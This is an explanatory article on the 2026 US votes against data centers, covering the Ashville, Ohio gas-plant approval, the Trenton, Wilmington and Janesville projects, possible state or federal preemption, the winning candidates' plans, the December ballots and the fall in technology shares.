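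## What has the vote changed so far?

The local measures have already changed where some companies can build. The politicians who won on November 3 have changed much less, because most don't take office until January. Of the 40 results that went against data centers, 31 are legally binding and nine are advisory.

### When do the measures take effect?

Where voters rejected a change, the old rules stay in place. In Wilmington, officials tried to rezone four residential parcels as industrial, and voters refused. The proposed $6 billion data center can't be built there unless the city rezones the land again, and residents could then force another vote.

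An approved measure generally takes effect on the date set in its text or soon after election officials certify the result. In Ohio, a city ordinance that voters pass by petition normally takes effect five days after certification, so most of the state's new bans were probably in force by December. Maine's three six-month moratoriums will expire in 2027 unless the towns extend them.

A ban may not stop a project that officials have already approved. If the rules change after a developer has obtained a valid permit and spent substantial money relying on it, American courts generally let the developer finish the building. In Ohio, this protection can begin as soon as the developer files a proper permit application. A new ban therefore mostly affects projects that still need land, zoning or permits.

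Trenton has one project in planning and another under construction. *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (Nissley, 2026) reports that the ban blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project. Amazon might still build on that land without annexation, because the ban applies only within city limits, but it would need water and permits from somebody else. Nissley also reported that the vote put in doubt a facility the developer Prologis is already building. If Prologis has its permits, it can probably finish, though the ban could prevent it from adding more buildings later.

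The same reasoning applies in Piqua, where the city commission approved Meta's data center a year before voters banned new ones. Recalling three of the commissioners doesn't cancel that approval.

### Ashville: voters said no, and the state said yes

EdgeConneX wants to build two data centers and a gas-fired power plant in Ashville, a village about 25 miles south of Columbus. In April the village council approved a summary of terms with the company and declared the matter an emergency, which under Ohio law can protect a decision from a referendum. Opponents collected enough signatures anyway. The village's fiscal officer refused to pass them to the county elections board, and a resident, Laura McNamara-Smith, sued.

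The Ohio Supreme Court ruled for McNamara-Smith, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*. The village had argued that it needed to avoid delay, but the court said that every emergency measure is meant to avoid delay and that the village had not explained why waiting the usual 30 days would hurt the project. The decision makes it harder for other Ohio councils to keep a data center deal from voters by calling it urgent.

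The court left open another ground for blocking a vote. Ohio voters can overturn a council's legislative acts, which set policy, but not its administrative acts, which carry out existing policy. Pickaway County's elections board could have stopped the Ashville vote on that ground but unanimously allowed it, as WYSU's *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters* (2026) reported. By September the court had also ordered a city in southwest Ohio to put a proposed ban to a vote.

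Ashville's voters rejected the terms by 1,469 to 331. Sixteen days later, on November 19, the Ohio Power Siting Board approved the 800 MW gas plant (Thomas, 2026, *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant*). The plant will have 66 gas engines and eight turbines and will supply only the data centers.

The board, which licenses large power plants in Ohio, has no authority over data centers, according to a state announcement in Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). In its opinion, the board acknowledged the vote but concluded that it could still issue the permit, according to The Columbus Focal's *Ohio Regulators Approve 800-Megawatt Gas Plant for Ashville Data Center* (2026). The board found that the plant served the public interest, citing economic benefits, the developer's promises on noise and construction hours, and support from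 the school district and the village council. The council's support is a questionable basis for that finding, since more than four in five voters had just rejected the council's own deal.

Tristan Rader, a Democratic state representative and nonvoting member of the board, accused Ohio of "a huge double standard for fossil fuels and renewables". Ohio has denied or blocked renewable energy projects because of local objections, as Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash* noted. Rader has a good point, because a 2021 state law lets counties block large wind and solar farms but not gas plants.

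The vote may still matter a great deal because it presumably ended EdgeConneX's exemption from Ashville's own moratorium on data centers. Most of the deal's terms were non-binding, but the exemption was one of four binding provisions. If the moratorium is still in force, EdgeConneX has permission to build a power plant but not the buildings that would use the power. Without a grid connection, the plant has no other customer.

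The village could also lose up to $102 million that EdgeConneX had agreed to pay toward local needs. If the company finds a way to build without the village's cooperation, residents could get the gas plant without the payments. The council could negotiate new terms, but opponents have already shown they can force a vote.

### Could a state or federal law override the measures?

Ohio's constitution gives cities broad power to govern themselves, but a general state law usually overrides a local regulation that conflicts with it. The legislature could therefore try to limit or cancel the new bans.

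The Ohio legislature could pass such a law most easily before January, while Republicans still hold both the legislature and the governor's office. A Democrat then becomes governor and could veto it, and Republicans lost their supermajority in the Ohio House, according to Bonatesta. Conserve Ohio, the group behind the 25 MW template, wants lawmakers to use the same weeks to pass a 12-month statewide moratorium instead, The Highland County Press reported. The group's proposed constitutional amendment would be safer for opponents than local bans or a moratorium because the legislature couldn't repeal it.

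State law can already limit local control over power plants. In *The Power Plant Next Door*, written for the advocacy group Innovation Ohio, Goodnight (2026) argued that a community approving a data center may not realize it is also opening the way to a power plant that only the state can refuse. In Hilliard, Amazon's cloud business got approval for a 228-unit gas-powered installation through an accelerated state process.

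On the day it approved the Ashville plant, the siting board also approved a 1,350 MW gas plant and a large battery for a Vantage data center campus near Millersport, east of Columbus (Zuckerman, 2026, *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers*). By Thomas's count, the two approvals raised Ohio's permitted on-site gas capacity for data centers from 1.3 GW to 3.5 GW. Plants like these should spare other customers much of the cost of new power lines and generation, but they expose people living nearby to noise and fumes.

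The governor appoints the state agency heads who hold most of the board's voting seats, so the next governor could change the board's membership without changing the law. New members would arrive too late to affect the two permits unless a court or the board reopened them.

President Trump is perhaps the industry's biggest champion, and the Associated Press expected that he might stall any federal crackdown. After the election he said he "doesn't mind guardrails" and would work with Democrats on AI safeguards, according to Information Age's *Tech shares hammered as US voters reject data centres* (2026). He was speaking about AI in general, so the remark gives little indication of where companies may build.

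Trump had earlier attacked state AI laws as a cumbersome "patchwork". His executive order of December 2025 called for a federal law to override many of them, but it exempted state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. A president can't cancel a town's zoning by order. Congress could probably override some local bans, but Democrats will control both chambers from January, and many of them campaigned against data centers. If they passed a national moratorium, Trump could veto it.

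### What has happened to the projects?

Janesville's voters have more control over their site than most, because the city owns it. In February the city council was considering a plan by Viridian Partners for an 11-building, 800 MW campus costing about $8 billion, Ballotpedia News reported. That is almost 18 times the new $450 million limit, so the plan now needs a citywide vote, as would any later plan above the limit if voters reject this one. A developer would probably find this measure harder to challenge than a ban that applied to private land, because the city, like any landowner, can usually decline to sell.

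| Place | Project | What the vote did | Position after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashville, Ohio | EdgeConneX, two data centers and a gas plant | Rejected the village's terms | State approved the gas plant |
| Trenton, Ohio | Amazon, on 600 acres outside the city | Banned data centers | Annexation blocked |
| Trenton, Ohio | Prologis, under construction | Banned data centers | In doubt |
| Wilmington, Ohio | $6 billion data center | Rejected the rezoning | Needs new zoning or another site |
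| Janesville, Wisconsin | Viridian, $8 billion campus | Required voter approval | Needs a citywide vote |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Applied Digital, under construction | Rejected a review rule for future projects | Unaffected |

The known targets of these measures were projects by companies other than OpenAI. OpenAI's site in Effingham County, Georgia, faced a two-week delay and a layout change in November, but the delay began on election day, before the votes were counted.

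Some developers are trying smaller projects. *Johnson Creek Weighs Smaller Data Center In Era Of Big Backlash* (Schulz, 2026) reports that RadiusDC is proposing a data center in Johnson Creek, Wisconsin, that the company says would use far less power and water than the largest sites. This could satisfy people who object mainly to water use and bills, but it would be less likely to satisfy those who don't trust the industry at all.

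Local officials elsewhere have also kept moving toward limits. In mid-November the city council of St. Cloud, Minnesota, rejected new rules for data centers and voted 4–3 to consider a one-year moratorium after a public hearing in December (Marohn 2026, *St. Cloud rejects new rules for data centers, moves closer to moratorium*). The moratorium could easily fail, because one member changing sides would reverse the majority.

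### What are the winners proposing?

David Crowley, Wisconsin's governor-elect, is in the best position to deliver on his data center ideas: disclosure of water and energy use, community support for projects, and protection for ratepayers. Democrats won both chambers of the state legislature from Republicans, so they could pass these ideas without Republican votes. Two days after the election, the ideas were still under discussion and had not become a bill.

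His campaign promise to abolish the sales tax exemption for data centers could cost developers more than any of the three. Wisconsin's state sales tax is 5%, so a company buying $1 billion of servers would owe $50 million. Companies replace data center servers every few years, so they would pay the tax repeatedly. The wording of the repeal would determine whether existing sites, such as the Stargate site in Port Washington, have to pay.

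In Texas, Gina Hinojosa says she intends to go ahead with restrictions on data center construction, according to Information Age. She faces a harder task than Crowley because she will probably need Republican votes for a freeze. Democrats won the Texas House, but Bonatesta did not list the state Senate among the chambers that changed hands. Hinojosa might get some Republican votes for a narrower law, since her defeated opponent, Greg Abbott, had also called for limits in rural areas and an end to tax incentives.

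Democrats also gained full control of state government in Minnesota, Pennsylvania, Nevada and Michigan, ABC News reported. That makes new laws easier to pass there, but it's still unclear what they will contain. Lawmakers who campaigned on lower electricity bills may prefer to set rules on who pays for the grid rather than pass a data center moratorium, which would cost their towns tax revenue.

### The December votes

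Data centers' clearest win of the year came in Clarksville, Arkansas. On December 1, voters there approved up to $55 billion in industrial revenue bonds for a Serverfarm project already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The city council had approved the financing in July, but opponents forced the vote by submitting 425 signatures against each of two ordinances.

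The $55 billion is less alarming than it sounds because, with bonds of this kind, a city typically borrows in its own name but owes investors only what the company pays it. As in Effingham County, the city takes title to the property so that the company can make agreed payments instead of paying property tax. That tax break is usually the main benefit to the company, which often buys the bonds itself.

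One ordinance covered up to $50 billion for equipment and improvements, and the other up to $5 billion for land, according to McCauley. The total is more than eight times the project's reported cost of $6.6 billion. The city most likely set a high limit to leave room for expansion and for many years of replacement servers.

A "no" vote might have ended Serverfarm's tax arrangement, and perhaps the agreed payments to the city, while construction continued. Voters were not deciding whether the company could build. Harwood's ballot measure also couldn't stop the data center being built there. Two towns are too few to establish a rule, but opposition may well weaken once a project looks inevitable and the remaining question is money.

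Including Clarksville's two measures, voters had decided 49 data center measures in 2026 and sided against data centers on 46 of them. Two more votes were due later in December.

Hollis, Maine, votes on December 8 on a 180-day moratorium on data centers. The town's select board originally proposed a minimum size of 25,000 square feet. On November 4, the day after the election, the board cut that to 2,500 square feet, about the size of a large house. The moratorium would now cover almost any commercial data center, however little power it used.

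On December 15, Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a data center ban that more than 700 residents petitioned for. Stark Power wants to build a $3.4 billion data center there, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026). The measure would forbid data centers that use 25 MW or more, the same limit as the Ohio template. It counts the combined demand of multiple data centers, so a developer couldn't avoid the ban by splitting a 200 MW campus into ten 20 MW pieces.

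This vote will be a better test of opinion in North Dakota than Harwood was. Stark Power hasn't started construction and still needs the city's approval, so a yes vote could stop the project.

### Did the election cause the fall in technology shares?

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell about 5% on November 5, two days after the election. The broader S&P 500 fell 4%. The seven biggest technology companies together lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Information Age reported that almost five Nasdaq shares fell for every one that rose.

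Information Age treated the election as the main cause and dated the start of the sell-off to Hinojosa's victory. The explanation is plausible because investors value AI companies and chip makers on the expectation that their sales will grow every year, which depends on continued data center construction. A freeze in Texas would reduce demand for chips much more than a ban in a small Ohio town.

The election may not be the whole explanation, though. Regardless of who won, investors may also have worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would earn enough.

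The timing gives some reason to look for other causes. Investors usually react to election results within hours, and this drop came on the second day after the vote, though some races took time to settle.

The losses also spread well beyond companies that build or equip data centers. Shares in Atlassian, an Australian project-management software company, fell 14% despite strong results. The Nasdaq recovered 1.68% before the weekend, although no state had changed its data center plans in the meantime.
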